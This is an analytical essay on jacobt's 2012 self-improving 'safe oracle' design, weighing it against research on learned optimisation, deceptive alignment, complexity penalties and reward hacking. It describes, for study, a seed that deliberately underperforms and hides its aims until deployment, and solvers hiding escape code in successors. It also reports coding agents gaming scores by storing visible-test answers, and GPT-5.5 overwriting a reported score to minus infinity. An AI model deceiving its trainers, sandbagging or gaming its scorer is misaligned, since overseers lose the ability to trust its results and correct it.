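P is the total effort available for training, and N is the number of kinds of problem, each of which needs a completely different strategy. The program does x bits of search on each problem, and f(x) is the training effort needed to produce a program that can search that well. Training has to divide whatever effort remains after that among all N kinds, but the program can apply all x bits to whichever problem it faces.

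Suppose that P is 1,000 bits and that each bit of search ability takes 50 bits of training. Putting all of P into search then gives 20 bits per problem, however many kinds of problem there are. Putting it all into tuning gives 100 bits per problem if there are 10 kinds, but only 10 bits if there are 100. Search gives more than tuning once there are more than 50 kinds.

Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model rests on questionable simplifications. Real problems overlap, so tuning for one often helps with others, and the effort needed to build a good search probably depends somewhat on the problems. Still, jacobt wanted the training problems to cover a wide range, which favours search. The penalty for each step works against search, because a ready-made rule takes fewer steps. But Hubinger and colleagues note that while such a penalty makes searching programs less likely, it also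 makes those that do arise more likely to search for something easy to compute in place of the real objective.

### Why a learned goal can differ from the score

A scorer grades outputs, so if two goals lead to the same outputs on every training problem, selection cannot favour one over the other. Suppose a program learns to find its way through mazes to a door, and the door is always the only red object in training. "Reach the door" and "reach something red" then get the same score. In a new maze with blue doors and red furniture, a program with the second goal will navigate just as skilfully to the furniture.

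More careful training data may not fix this. Hubinger and colleagues describe a button that always turns on a lamp ten seconds after it is pressed, where the score depends only on the lamp. The delay between the press and the reward is enough to show that the lamp is what counts. But a program whose goal is to press the button and a program whose goal is to have the lamp on will both press the button as often as they can, so selecting programs by their output can keep either one.

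A substitute goal can even have an advantage. Working out what leads to a high score takes computation every time, and a program whose goal is to get the things that usually lead there can use that computation to get them. For example, a cleaning robot whose goal is to get dust into its vacuum cleaner cleans well as long as the floor is the easiest source of dust, but when it comes across a potted plant, it vacuums up the soil. Hubinger and colleagues expect more pressure towards substitute goals in complicated environments, where a substitute saves more computation and there are more substitutes to choose from.

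In February 2012, a reader of jacobt's original comment had made a similar objection about self-improvement. To grade one rewrite, the scorer must run it on every training problem. If there are a thousand problems and the rewrite uses nearly all of its million steps on each, grading it takes about a billion steps. The solver's first attempt at improving itself is limited to a million steps, enough for one problem. After ten failures it has enough steps to grade about one such rewrite in full, and after twenty about a thousand. A solver can't find a better program in a huge space of possible programs by grading them one at a time, so it needs a standard that takes less computation to apply.

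The reader compared the solver to a chess program. The aim in chess is to win, but a program of limited power does better by maximising its advantage in pieces seven half-moves ahead. The reader argued that a solver good enough to improve itself would likewise be maximising something other than the score, so the framework might contain an AI with aims of its own.

jacobt conceded that the cost was a difficulty and suggested giving the solver more time, or letting it study the scorer's source code and reason about what would do well without running it. At worst the solver would fail to find improvements. Later, under the full proposal, jacobt allowed that there might be "goal drift", in which programs have some other goal that nevertheless makes them good at solving problems. jacobt did not know how likely this was, but pointed out that "just solve the damn problems" is a simple goal and leads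 to good performance.

That reply is stronger for this design than it would be for evolution, because the solver needs very little code to refer to the goal. It only has to run the checker and keep the best answer. The reply's weakness is that the simplest goal to write down may take many steps to use. The loop penalises steps as well as length, so a solver that relies on a good substitute for the checker may score better than one that keeps running the checker itself.

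The reader was probably right that a capable solver would use substitutes for the full score, but it doesn't follow that these would be dangerous aims. A chess program that counts pieces may take a pawn and allow a checkmate eight half-moves later, but it doesn't pursue anything outside the game. The solver's substitutes would likely be "does well on these twenty sample problems" or "resembles code that did well before". If one of these misleads the solver, the result is a bad rewrite, which the loop rejects when it runs the full scorer at the end.

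### Planning that nobody programmed

In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues had no clear case of a trained network that had learned to search without help from its designers. A network trained to play the puzzle game Sokoban has since become a good candidate. The player has to push boxes onto marked targets and can't pull them, so one push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. Good play therefore requires looking ahead.

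*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game by model-free reinforcement learning. This training strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward and gives the network no simulator or planning procedure. The network's architecture does let it process each position several times before it moves. Bush and colleagues trained it on 250 million moves on 8-by-8 boards with four boxes and four targets.

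For a network to count as planning, Bush and colleagues required it to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. To look for plans, they trained probes to read from the network's internal activity whether the player would later step onto each square and from which side, and whether a box would later leave it and in which direction. Each probe had only 160 adjustable numbers, so it had little capacity to work out a plan itself. Probes trained on the raw picture of the board did far worse. When the researchers drew the readings as arrows, they saw connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. In some levels the network first formed a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked.

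When the player was forced to stand still for the first five moves of a level, the network had 15 extra rounds of computation, and the plan read out by the probes became steadily more accurate. During training, the network began to form these internal plans at the same time as it began to solve more levels when given extra computation.

A probe might detect information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also altered the plans. They built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long route, and 200 in which a box could. They then added signals to the network's activity that meant "never" on the short route, and signals at the start of the long route that pointed along it. The player took the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer they altered, compared with 28% to 34% for random signals of similar strength. Boxes took it in 56% to 81% of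 cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random signals. The results for random signals varied a lot between trials, but the trained signals did better in every layer.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found where a network of the same design stores its plan. They classed 59 of its 96 channels, which are grids of numbers matching the squares of the board, as storing future moves. A high value at a square in a "push right" channel means that a box there will go right. Erasing the stored memory of these 59 channels led to a 57.6% drop in the share of levels solved, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. To control for the number of channels, they erased a random 37 of the 59, and the drop was still 41.3%.

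The network's weights extend a path one square at a time and tend to continue it straight until something is in the way. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which travel back along the path and erase its last few steps, so that another path can replace it. Taufeeque and colleagues used this understanding to get a network trained on 10 by 10 boards to solve a 40 by 40 board, by multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4. They found the same kinds of channels and weights in four other separately trained networks.

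Training supplied only a score, and it produced a program that lays out future moves, drops bad ones and acts on the rest. This is direct evidence against the general form of premise 2, that a filter leaves only reflexes behind. However, the evidence comes mainly from one game and from a small family of networks whose architecture is well suited to grids. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a simplified Pac-Man and in a more ordinary type of network, but they leave open whether a generic network would learn to plan in a generic environment.

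### What general competence requires

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent which is good enough at a wide enough range of goals must contain a predictive model of its environment, however the agent was built. This world model estimates, for every state and action, the probability of each possible next state.

The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions, and rules that do not change. The agent sees the full state and can get from any state to any other. It takes a goal as input and acts without randomness. A goal can be a chain of up to n steps ("reach this, then that") or a choice between such chains. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

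The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a door 30% of the time. Give the agent a goal that it can meet in either of two ways: pull the lever 100 times and see the door open at most k times, or pull it 100 times and see it open more than k times. The agent must commit itself by its first action. When k is 10, a competent agent bets on "more", and when k is 50 it bets on "at most". The value of k at which it switches will be close to 30, so an observer can read off the probability from the agent's choices without opening it up. If p is the true probability of a transition, the error in the estimate is at most

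√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For p = 0.5 and an agent that achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate, the error bound is about 0.075 at n = 101 and 0.024 at n = 1,001. Longer chains of steps require a more accurate model. Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the average error still shrank at about the predicted rate.

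Two later papers relaxed those assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments they cannot fully see, and showed that a smaller range of goals is enough. An agent therefore can't avoid learning about its environment by randomising. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only that the agent does well on average. If one side of a bet wins 80% of the time and the other 20%, an agent that falls 5% short of the best possible result can be choosing the wrong side at most 6.7% of the time, because each wrong choice cuts its chance of winning by three quarters. Its behaviour has to distinguish good bets from bad ones, and in environments it can only partly see, this requires a memory that distinguishes between histories with different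 futures.

These results make it hard to believe in a broadly capable agent that only has reflexes. They weaken jacobt's argument less than they may seem to, for three reasons. First, Richens and colleagues point out that they prove a model exists in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent uses it to plan. Second, a model is not a goal, because predicting an outcome is different from pursuing it. Third, they prove that an agent whose goals all concern the next state need not have a model. The 2012 solver stops after giving one answer, so it is closer to that exception than to an agent pursuing a long chain of goals.

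Nayebi adds that the range of tasks determines which structure an agent must have. No theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions that its tasks never test. A solver selected on puzzles must represent whatever matters for solving them, but not necessarily the computer it runs on or the people who read its answers. These theorems don't rule out that it represents those too.

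### From the puzzle to the world outside

The Sokoban network plans dozens of moves ahead, but as far as anyone has found, its plans concern only boxes, walls and the player's own position. To become the kind of system people worry about, it would need to represent things outside the game, such as its hardware, its operators or the next round of training. It would also need a preference about them that persists from one level to the next, and knowledge of how its moves could affect them. Getting better at Sokoban would not by itself give it any of these.

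A general problem solver might acquire the representation because it helps solve problems. One reader of jacobt's first comment observed that people creative enough to devise better algorithms also tend to be creative enough to ask why someone is setting these particular questions. If a solver ever scored higher because it modelled the world behind the questions, the loop would keep that solver. Another reader, commenting on the full proposal, suggested giving the system only abstract mathematical problems, from which it provably could not infer enough about the outside world, and restoring it to its earlier state after every problem. But some of the uses jacobt listed, such as protein folding, involve data about the world, and a solver could learn from that data.

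The preference is harder to explain. The reader who had brought up calculus supported jacobt with an analogy. A medieval peasant must chop more wood than his neighbours every day or be executed. He has a computer but no manual. He could in theory use it to break into a bank and buy his freedom, but none of the small steps towards learning how would help him chop today's wood, so he never takes them. Similarly, a solver that gets no reward for simple actions in the outside world has no way to work up to complicated ones.

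This is a good reason to think that a solver that starts with no knowledge of the world and no goals in it would stay that way for some time. The same reasoning would not apply to a solver that already had knowledge of how to act in the world.

### A seed with aims of its own

The commenter who asked jacobt about a seed with its own aims gave the example of a crude simulation of a human brain that wants to take over the world. If such a seed knew the set-up, it would have good reason to do well on the training problems, because a rewrite would replace it if it scored low, and so its score would not reveal its values.

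An exchange under the original comment described how this could happen. The seed solves the sample problems badly on purpose. Asked for a better solver, it returns a faster copy of itself that remembers the plan and solves them slightly less badly. The programmers see steady progress. Eventually the copies reach the highest score they can get, and people start to use the system on real problems. It then gives answers that serve its own ends. The loop has worked as designed at every stage. The complexity penalty would favour a version without the extra aims, but the seed writes the new versions and would not propose that one, so a person would have to.

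Hubinger and colleagues give a small example of why good behaviour under test is the best policy for such a program. A robot on a grid is scored on reaching corner A, but it wants to reach corner B. It will make five trips. If it goes to B on either of the first two, training corrects it, and from then on it wants A. Going to B on the first trip therefore gets it there only once, while going to A twice lets it reach B on the other three trips. A robot that understood this and cared about all five trips would go to A until the corrections stopped.

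Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment and list three conditions for it. The program's goal must extend beyond the next modification. The program must know that it is being selected and have some idea of the criterion. It must also expect the threat of modification to end. The 2012 design comes close to meeting the last two conditions for any solver capable of using the information it is given, because the self-improvement puzzle contains the scorer's source code and the finished solver is meant to be used on new problems. The design does nothing to meet the first condition, so much depends on whether the seed already meets it. Once a program behaves deceptively, its outputs in training no longer depend on its goal, so Hubinger and colleagues argue that there is little pressure left to change that goal.

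Their analysis mostly assumes a training process that adjusts an existing program in small steps. jacobt's solver has no access to its own code, which would make it harder for a seed to copy itself, but a seed that represented its own aims could still write them down again.

jacobt's condition was that the seed should have no drives relating to the outside world, and most machine learning techniques, jacobt pointed out, have none. The commenter replied that most machine learning techniques could not drive this kind of self-improvement either. A seed that could would not look like them, and the argument would have to ask "quite a lot" of it.

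jacobt's condition is reasonable if people write the seed line by line, because they can then see whether they have put in any aims. It is much harder to meet if the seed comes out of training, as a seed built today probably would, most likely as a language model. Researchers published the design of the Sokoban network in 2019. Six years later, Taufeeque and colleagues still could not say what 21 of its 96 channels were for, and that network has only ever had to push boxes.

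## What a complexity penalty rewards

Nobody could read through a trained seed and remove its unwanted aims by hand, so the 2012 design would have to rely on its complexity penalty. According to Premise 3, the penalty would remove these aims because a solver loses points for every unit of length. This argument works for code that contributes nothing to the score. It is less clear whether the penalty would remove code that raises the score but could also serve other ends, such as code for general planning.

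### Description length and overfitting

The description length of a thing is the length of the shortest description, in some fixed language, that reproduces it exactly. A thousand digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have a short description, because a one-line program can print them. The results of a thousand coin tosses almost certainly need about one bit per toss, whatever the language. No general procedure can find the shortest program for every output, so in practice people compress the thing and treat the compressed size as an upper estimate. jacobt's scorer does this with the solver's source code.

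Occam's razor is the advice to prefer the simpler of two explanations that fit the facts equally well. The minimum description length principle, from statistics, also covers explanations that do not fit equally well. Suppose someone sends a friend a set of measurements as a formula followed by the errors it leaves. Under this principle, the best formula is the one that makes the whole message shortest. If ten points lie scattered around a straight line, a curve with ten adjustable numbers can pass through all of them and leave no errors, but the ten numbers take up as much room as the points did. The curve also overfits: it swings about between the points and is likely to predict an eleventh one badly. A straight line needs only two numbers and a small correction for each point.

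More data justifies a more complex rule, because the rule goes into the message once and saves bits on every data point. A rule that is 500 bits longer than its rival but saves one bit per example gives a shorter total message from the 501st example onward. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) models neural network training this way, and predicts that a network will switch to a more complex solution when the saving on the data exceeds the extra length.

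It is harder to explain why simple models should do well on new data. A common explanation of why very large neural networks generalise is that training implicitly favours simple models. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that this does not explain why favouring them is good. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) identifies tasks on which the usual preference for simplicity reduces networks' accuracy. jacobt argued that a simple solver that does well on a variety of problems should also do well on new ones. This is plausible if the problems have a lot of structure in common, but the argument assumes that they do.

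### Four solvers and their scores

Without a penalty, as jacobt noted, a list of known answers would win. The formula subtracts 0.1 points for each unit of length from the total points, then divides the result by the number of problems. The table below applies it to four imaginary solvers with illustrative lengths and averages, ignoring running time. The list of answers uses 8 units for each answer plus 200 for the lookup code, so it grows with the number of problems.

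| Solver | Length | Average before penalty | Score with 1,000 problems | Score with 100,000 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of answers | 8,200 | 1.00 | (1,000 − 820) ÷ 1,000 = 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Plain solver | 1,500 | 0.60 | (600 − 150) ÷ 1,000 = 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Plain solver with a planning module | 2,500 | 0.80 | (800 − 250) ÷ 1,000 = 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Program that exploits a fault in the scorer | 100 | 1.00 | (1,000 − 10) ÷ 1,000 = 0.99 | 1.00 |

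The penalty does what jacobt wanted with the list of answers, which drops from a perfect score to last place.

The planning module is 1,000 units long and incurs a penalty of 100 points. Spread over 1,000 problems, that is 0.1 per problem, so the module raises the net score if it adds more than 0.1 to the average. Here it adds 0.2. With 100,000 problems, the penalty is only 0.001 per problem, so the module would raise the net score even if it solved just 101 more of them.

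The overview at the top of *Yet another safe oracle AI proposal* gives a different formula from the code. It subtracts a constant times the solver's length from average performance, so the penalty doesn't depend on the number of problems. The code divides the penalty by the number of problems, which fits the minimum description length principle better, since a solver's length counts only once but its benefits recur. But this also means that a larger training set weakens the pressure against any particular piece of code, and a training set as varied as jacobt wanted would probably have to be large.

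The penalty can also reward memorising some of the answers. Each 8-unit answer incurs a penalty of 0.8 points and earns up to 1. Suppose the plain solver gets 600 problems fully right and fails the other 400. Adding the lookup code and the 400 missing answers brings its length to 4,900 and its score to (1,000 − 490) ÷ 1,000 = 0.51, up from 0.45, but none of that gain would carry over to new problems. More training problems would not help, because each one adds another answer that can be stored for the same penalty. With a penalty above 0.125 per unit, storing 8-unit answers would no longer raise the score, but at 0.2 neither would the planning module. Answers this short are plausible, since the right answer to jacobt's subset-sum example, "0,1,2,4", is seven characters long.

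In one experiment, a search selected a table of stored results over a working program. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, asked AI coding agents to write large pieces of software and scored them on visible tests, keeping other tests hidden. Asked for a C compiler, OpenAI's Codex wrote a genuine one of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same run, it produced a 2,900-line table that recognised the visible test programs and printed stored results. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search selected it for its higher visible score.

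A length penalty might have made this choice worse, because the table had fewer than half as many lines as the compiler, although such tables tend to compress poorly. SpecBench tasks have 59 visible tests on average. With so few tests, jacobt's formula gives a score of zero to anything longer than 590 units, which would rule out both the compiler and the table.

### Short general methods

The penalty favours code that adds a lot to the score for its length. General methods tend to do this because they help with many problems. For example, the total penalty is 300 points for ten special tricks of 300 units each, but only 100 points for one planning method that replaces all ten.

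A commenter on the 2012 post said it seemed easier to give a system general-purpose modelling and goal-orientation than to put together many particular behaviours, especially under a complexity penalty. The commenter thought a solver would benefit from a good model of mathematics, of the computing resources available to it and of the other programs it runs. They also expected that, if rapid self-improvement was possible at all, the loop would soon produce a solver that improved itself directly, making the loop's own self-improvement step redundant.

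jacobt had conceded part of this in another exchange. A commenter doubted that a hill-climbing program could ever step back from a method that was getting nowhere. jacobt replied that the solver could contain code to monitor its own behaviour, which would help with many of the sample problems without making it much more complex. If so, the penalty would keep that code. Self-monitoring is not an aim, but a system would need something like it to have aims concerning itself.

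Premise 3 holds in a narrow form. "Goal-orientation" may only mean the ability to plan for whatever goal a problem supplies, which does not require a stored aim. If storing an aim takes 20 units and changes none of the answers, the penalty is 2 points, or 0.002 of the score with 1,000 problems. The loop accepts any strict improvement, so a version without the aim would replace one with it as soon as it was proposed. With 100,000 problems the penalty shrinks to 0.00002 of the score, and any tiny advantage that came with the aim would outweigh it.

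Faults in the scorer are more serious, because the exploit in the table scores 0.99 and no legitimate solver of a realistic length could match it. A 2,500-unit solver that answered all 1,000 problems correctly and instantly would score only 0.75. The penalty could also favour the worse kind of exploit, as jacobt admitted. If a specific pattern of memory accesses takes 400 units, it scores 0.96, while a general instruction to raise the score variable that takes 100 units scores 0.99. A solver with the general instruction would look for ways to raise the variable, and it could keep finding them after programmers fixed the original fault.

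### Whether the smallest solver can have aims of its own

In *Open question* (2018), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem can be a "daemon". He meant a program with its own aims that performs well because doing so happens to serve them. A Boolean circuit is a network of logic gates with no loops. Each gate works once per input, so the number of gates is a rough measure of how much computation the circuit does. Length is a poor measure of a computer program's computation, because a short program can repeat a loop a billion times.

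Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit can't be a daemon, because a daemon has to use some of its gates to work out whether to perform well. If the answer is always yes, a smaller circuit could leave out that reasoning and simply perform well, and it would have no mechanism for doing otherwise. Premise 3 relies on the same intuition.

Christiano could not turn the intuition into a proof. He had no exact definition of a daemon, and he saw that its parts might be tangled in very complicated ways. In the extreme case, the daemon is deliberately scrambled, as in cryptography, so that no efficient procedure can turn it into the smaller circuit, even if that circuit exists. This is a practical problem for the 2012 design, because a shorter version without goals gives no protection until something has written it.

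He was more pessimistic about selecting for short programs, and was fairly convinced that daemons are a real problem for Solomonoff induction. This idealised method of prediction considers every program consistent with the data and gives shorter ones more weight. It sets no limit on running time, so a very short program could do an enormous amount of reasoning before making its prediction.

Evan Hubinger set out the reasoning in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019). Many short programs combine a powerful search with a simple goal, and the shortest program that solves a hard enough task is probably one of them. Most simple goals are not the one people intended, so the program may be deceptively aligned. A deceptively aligned program has to keep checking whether training is over, which takes time. A penalty on running time might therefore rule out deceptive programs that a penalty on length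 would not.

The 2012 design penalises both code length and computation steps. Suppose the check takes 50 units of code and 1,000 steps on each problem. With 1,000 problems, the code lowers the solver's score by 0.005 and the steps lower it by 0.001. With 100,000 problems, the code lowers the score by only 0.00005, but the steps still lower it by 0.001 because the solver runs the check on every problem. The penalty per step, which jacobt included to reward speed, would therefore be the more dependable safeguard in a large training set.

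Hubinger also argued that even a perfect penalty on computation would not be enough. Suppose the fastest way to solve some family of tasks is machine learning, which means searching for a rule that fits the given examples and then running it. Suppose also that on one of these tasks the search finds a deceptive program. Hubinger combined the whole family into a single large task. The smallest circuit that does well on the large task must contain the search, so when given the task with the deceptive solution, it finds that program and runs it. The circuit's aim is to find a good rule, and it has no hidden aim. But the penalty makes the search fast without making it look for fast programs, so any safety that comes from speed does not carry over to the programs it finds. Hubinger noted that a method that did pass this safety on might defeat the argument, and left open whether one exists.

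One commenter replied that people use machine learning because they do not know how to write the rule directly. If the rule exists, the commenter argued, a circuit with it built in should be faster than one that has to learn it. Hubinger gave the example of finding the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function. There are so many such functions that storing the answers would take more room than a general procedure for moving downhill. The commenter agreed that a table of answers would be worse but still expected good built-in rules of thumb to beat general learning. Another commenter noticed that the proof doesn't use any property of deception, so it would work equally well for any other behaviour. It shows that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks misbehaves on one of them, some single task also has a misbehaving smallest circuit. The proof does not establish that the fastest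 solution to any real task involves the kind of learning that Hubinger assumed.

Scientific inference, one of the uses jacobt listed, comes very close to that assumption because it is a search for short programs that fit the data. If some of those programs are deceptive, the solver could output one without having any aims itself.

Hubinger's claim that most simple goals are the wrong ones is weaker for puzzles than for tasks that involve human values. A full description of what people value would be very long, but solving the given problem is a simple goal, as jacobt pointed out. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a similar hope for language models, that human feedback might be close enough to human values for the intended behaviour to be the simplest way to fit it. Some evidence supports this, since neural networks tend to learn simpler functions first, and strong models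 trained on a weaker model's flawed answers can correct some of the flaws. But flawed feedback also rewards a model for answers that merely seem good, and which behaviour is simpler depends on how one measures simplicity. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith complained that arguments about whether simplicity favours scheming AI systems are often too vague about the measure they use. Hubinger measures simplicity by the length of the code needed to write the algorithm down.

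### What the penalty leaves out

The length of a program depends on the programming language. jacobt wrote the post's code in Python but said that a real version would use a language like Lisp. For any two general-purpose languages, the shortest programs for a task differ in length by no more than the size of a translator between them. Theorists often ignore this difference because its limit is fixed and matters less as the data grow. With 1,000 problems, though, the difference can matter a great deal, since a 5,000-unit translator would add a penalty of 500 points out of the 1,000 available. If the designers chose a language with a built-in planning command, the planning module might shrink from 1,000 units to 10. A gain of little more than 0.001 would then outweigh the module's penalty.

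The scorer also counts only the solver's own source code, not any software libraries that the sandbox provides, the checker that comes with each problem, or anything the solver builds while running. A 300-unit learning procedure could use its steps to construct a much larger program and run that on the problem. The penalty would apply only to the 300 units, although the larger program would do most of the computation.

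*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) uses description length in another way, to test whether an improvement is real. One AI agent, the explorer, searches for a good model using a validation set, which is data for comparing candidates. It then describes its method in a short prompt to another agent, the reproducer, which has the training data but not the explorer's code or the validation set. When the experimenters gave explorers access to the validation data and told them to maximise validation performance at all costs, the explorers overfitted, and at 38 of 102 checkpoints the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on held-out data. If such a gain comes from quirks of the validation set, the reproducer should lose it. The prompt can be short because the reproducer already knows a great deal about machine learning. The complexity of that knowledge isn't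 counted, much as the length of a program doesn't include the software libraries it uses.

The formula is hardest to apply to the kind of seed people would probably use today. A seed of a million units loses 100,000 points, so even if it solves every problem, it scores zero unless there are more than 100,000 problems. With 1,000 problems, the loop would replace it with the list of answers, which scores 0.18. A language model with a billion parameters, stored at one byte each and hard to compress further, would need more than 100 million problems to score above zero. Designers could make the penalty much smaller or apply it only to the code around the parameters. But a learned goal of the kind Hubinger and colleagues described would most likely be in the parameters.

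Another option is a hard limit on size. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) includes a task called Parameter Golf, in which AI agents try to produce the best language model that fits into 16 megabytes and trains in ten minutes on eight graphics processors. Size is not penalised below the limit, so there is no reason to remove a useless component unless the space is needed for something better.

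### Autoresearch and its preference for simpler code

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, released *autoresearch*, a small self-improvement loop that became widely popular. The repository has three main files (Karpathy, 2026). The first prepares the data and contains the scoring code, which the AI agent must not change. The second contains a small language model and its training procedure, and the agent may edit anything in it. The third contains instructions for the agent, which people edit. The agent changes the training file, trains the model for exactly five minutes, and keeps the change if the score improves. A single graphics processor can run about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 overnight.

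The score is validation bits per byte, the average number of bits the model would need to encode each byte of text it has not trained on. In minimum description length terms, this measures the data part of the message but not the length of the model. Karpathy put the preference for simple code in the agent's instructions instead. As paraphrased by Verdent, a company that sells AI coding tools, the rule is that a tiny improvement that adds ugly complexity is not worth keeping, but deleting code without losing performance is always worthwhile. The agent must therefore judge how much complexity a gain justifies, whereas jacobt tried to specify this in advance.

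Kahn (2026) reports in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that an agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that improved training. When Karpathy applied all 20 to a larger model, it trained 11% faster. Tobias Lütke, the head of the software company Shopify, tried the loop on his company's data and reported a 19% improvement after 37 experiments overnight. Kahn notes that the agent improves a much smaller model, not itself. Any simplicity rule therefore applies to about 630 lines of training code, not to the far more complex agent that writes the changes.

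Hundreds of experiments on the same validation data can also produce gains that are partly luck. adlrocha, in *Auto-research*, notes that some improvements from one session did not replicate in the next, and that Karpathy acknowledged the risk of overfitting to the validation set. Saponati (2026), in *research loops and self-improvement*, tested an extreme case by replacing the score with a fixed number plus random noise (standard deviation 0.02). The best of 100 such scores would be about 0.05 better than the average by chance alone. None of the three models tested identified the score as meaningless. GPT-5.5 detected that chance affected it and began trying different random seeds, the numbers that set the random choices in training. Changing a seed adds no code, so a preference for simplicity does not discourage it.

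Saponati also tried a score that never changed. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.3-Codex often detected a problem and then overwrote the reported value. GPT-5.5 eventually set it to minus infinity. That is the best possible score when lower is better, and writing it takes only a few characters.

*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar loop on a practical task, identifying which verses of the Quran someone had recited from an error-filled transcript. The instructions told the agents to prefer the simpler of two equally good solutions. Claude Code and Codex each had three runs on 258 recordings. Claude Code stopped early with 202 to 341 lines of general code. Codex wrote 387 to 486 lines and got an error score about ten times lower, largely by writing the answers to particular recordings into its program. Its final programs contained 19 to 41 verse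 numbers. The preference for simplicity applied only to ties, so it did not rule out memorised answers that improved the score. A length penalty as low as jacobt's might not have prevented this. The verse numbers have six digits, so each would lower the score by at most about 0.6 points, while solving one more problem can add a whole point.

Askarbekuly and colleagues then changed four things at once. They held back some of the recordings, removed the expected answers from the failure reports, told the agents about the held-back recordings, and isolated the runs from one another. The final programs no longer contained verse numbers, though the experiment can't show which change was responsible. In the second study, Codex's general method did better than Claude Code's on the held-back recordings, with an average error of 0.085 against 0.121 on the main parts of the task. The solver in the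 2012 design can read every training problem, so it could work out the answers and store them in its successor.

jacobt's plan to tune the penalty on held-out problems would reveal a solver that had memorised particular answers, but not one that had adapted to the kind of problems people happened to collect. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), coding agents improved a program using flight data from 2006. On held-out flights from the same year, the average gain over the starting code was 0.0280, and none of the 446 runs that followed the rules did worse than that code. On flights from 2007, the average gain fell to 0.0092, and 33 runs did worse.

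## Whether short-sighted selection prevents long-term plans

Held-out problems can expose a solver that has memorised its answers, but not one that answers well now to gain influence later. The 2012 design relies on greedy acceptance to prevent the second kind. According to premise 4, the loop rules out long-term plans because it keeps a rewrite only for its current score.

Suppose a solver spends 10,000 steps on each problem looking for ways to influence its operators. Those steps lower its score by 0.01, so an otherwise identical version without them would replace it. Any benefit from the influence would come after the scorer had finished, so it would not raise the solver's score. The solver could still think ahead within a puzzle. In a reply under *Yet another safe oracle AI proposal*, jacobt explained that it would do its best on the current problem but would not make plans that span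 several runs, such as giving an answer that causes trouble so that the operators let it out.

The target covers only the solver's immediate successor, so the solver has no reason to cooperate with its later descendants. One commenter found this the most intriguing part of the proposal, and expected that such cooperation would lead to the system escaping its box.

jacobt's story of the locked room makes the same point with a person who earns rewards for solving problems and designing a successor, and who dies before the successor exists. A reader asked whether this person also cares about future rewards. Someone who does might give up one unit of reward today for a 10% chance of 100 units later, which is worth 10 on average, and would hide a function in the successor that tries to free them. jacobt answered that the person can't be freed and does not see the successor as an extension of themselves,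 because a predecessor with the same attitude designed them. jacobt admitted that this seems circular and fell back on the good intentions of the people who write the seed.

The reply depends on the assumption that the person doesn't care about the future. The loop does not ensure this, because a successor with a hidden function gets the same marks if it gives the same answers.

### A short-sighted rule and a short-sighted program

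The selection rule in jacobt's loop is short-sighted because it uses only the current score. The loop can still keep a far-sighted program, meaning one whose behaviour depends on what happens after its current task. This is possible because the loop grades the program's answers and not the reasons for them.

One example is the seed described earlier that hides its aims until people use it on real problems. The loop does not reward such aims, but it also does not remove them when they do not lower the score.

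Short-sighted training can also produce far-sighted behaviour as a by-product. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of language models, which learn by predicting the next piece of text but write coherent paragraphs. Choosing one word well often depends on where the paragraph is going. The Sokoban network's plans were useful for a similar reason, though its training did count later rewards.

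Premise 4 thus rules out one source of long-term aims, direct reward for their later effects. A solver could still have such aims because its seed had them, or because they came with an ability that raised its score.

### Predictions that change what they predict

In October 2019 the AI safety researcher Abram Demski published *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a short story that links to jacobt's post. In the story, a company has built a machine that answers questions about the future, and people argue over whether a system trained only to predict could end up manipulating the world.

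Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing if a machine forecasts 10%. If the machine forecasts 99%, depositors rush to withdraw their money and the chance of failure rises to 99%. Either forecast would match the bank's actual chance of failing. Forecasts are commonly penalised by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with failure counted as 1 and survival as 0. The average penalty is 0.09 for the 10% forecast and 0.0099 for the 99% forecast. A machine that chose the forecast with the lowest expected penalty would therefore forecast 99%, which would almost certainly cause the bank to fail.

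An engineer in the story doubts that the machine works this way. The machine has an internal model that assigns probabilities to events, and its answer is what that model predicts. It does not compare the effects of different possible announcements.

But training might gradually produce the same result. Suppose any forecast above 30% frightens so many depositors that failure becomes more likely than forecast. After a forecast of 40%, banks fail more than 40% of the time, so training raises the next forecast. That frightens more depositors, and the process continues until the forecasts match a high failure rate. This can happen without any part of the machine searching for a self-fulfilling prophecy. A machine that could anticipate the process might give the high forecast from the start.

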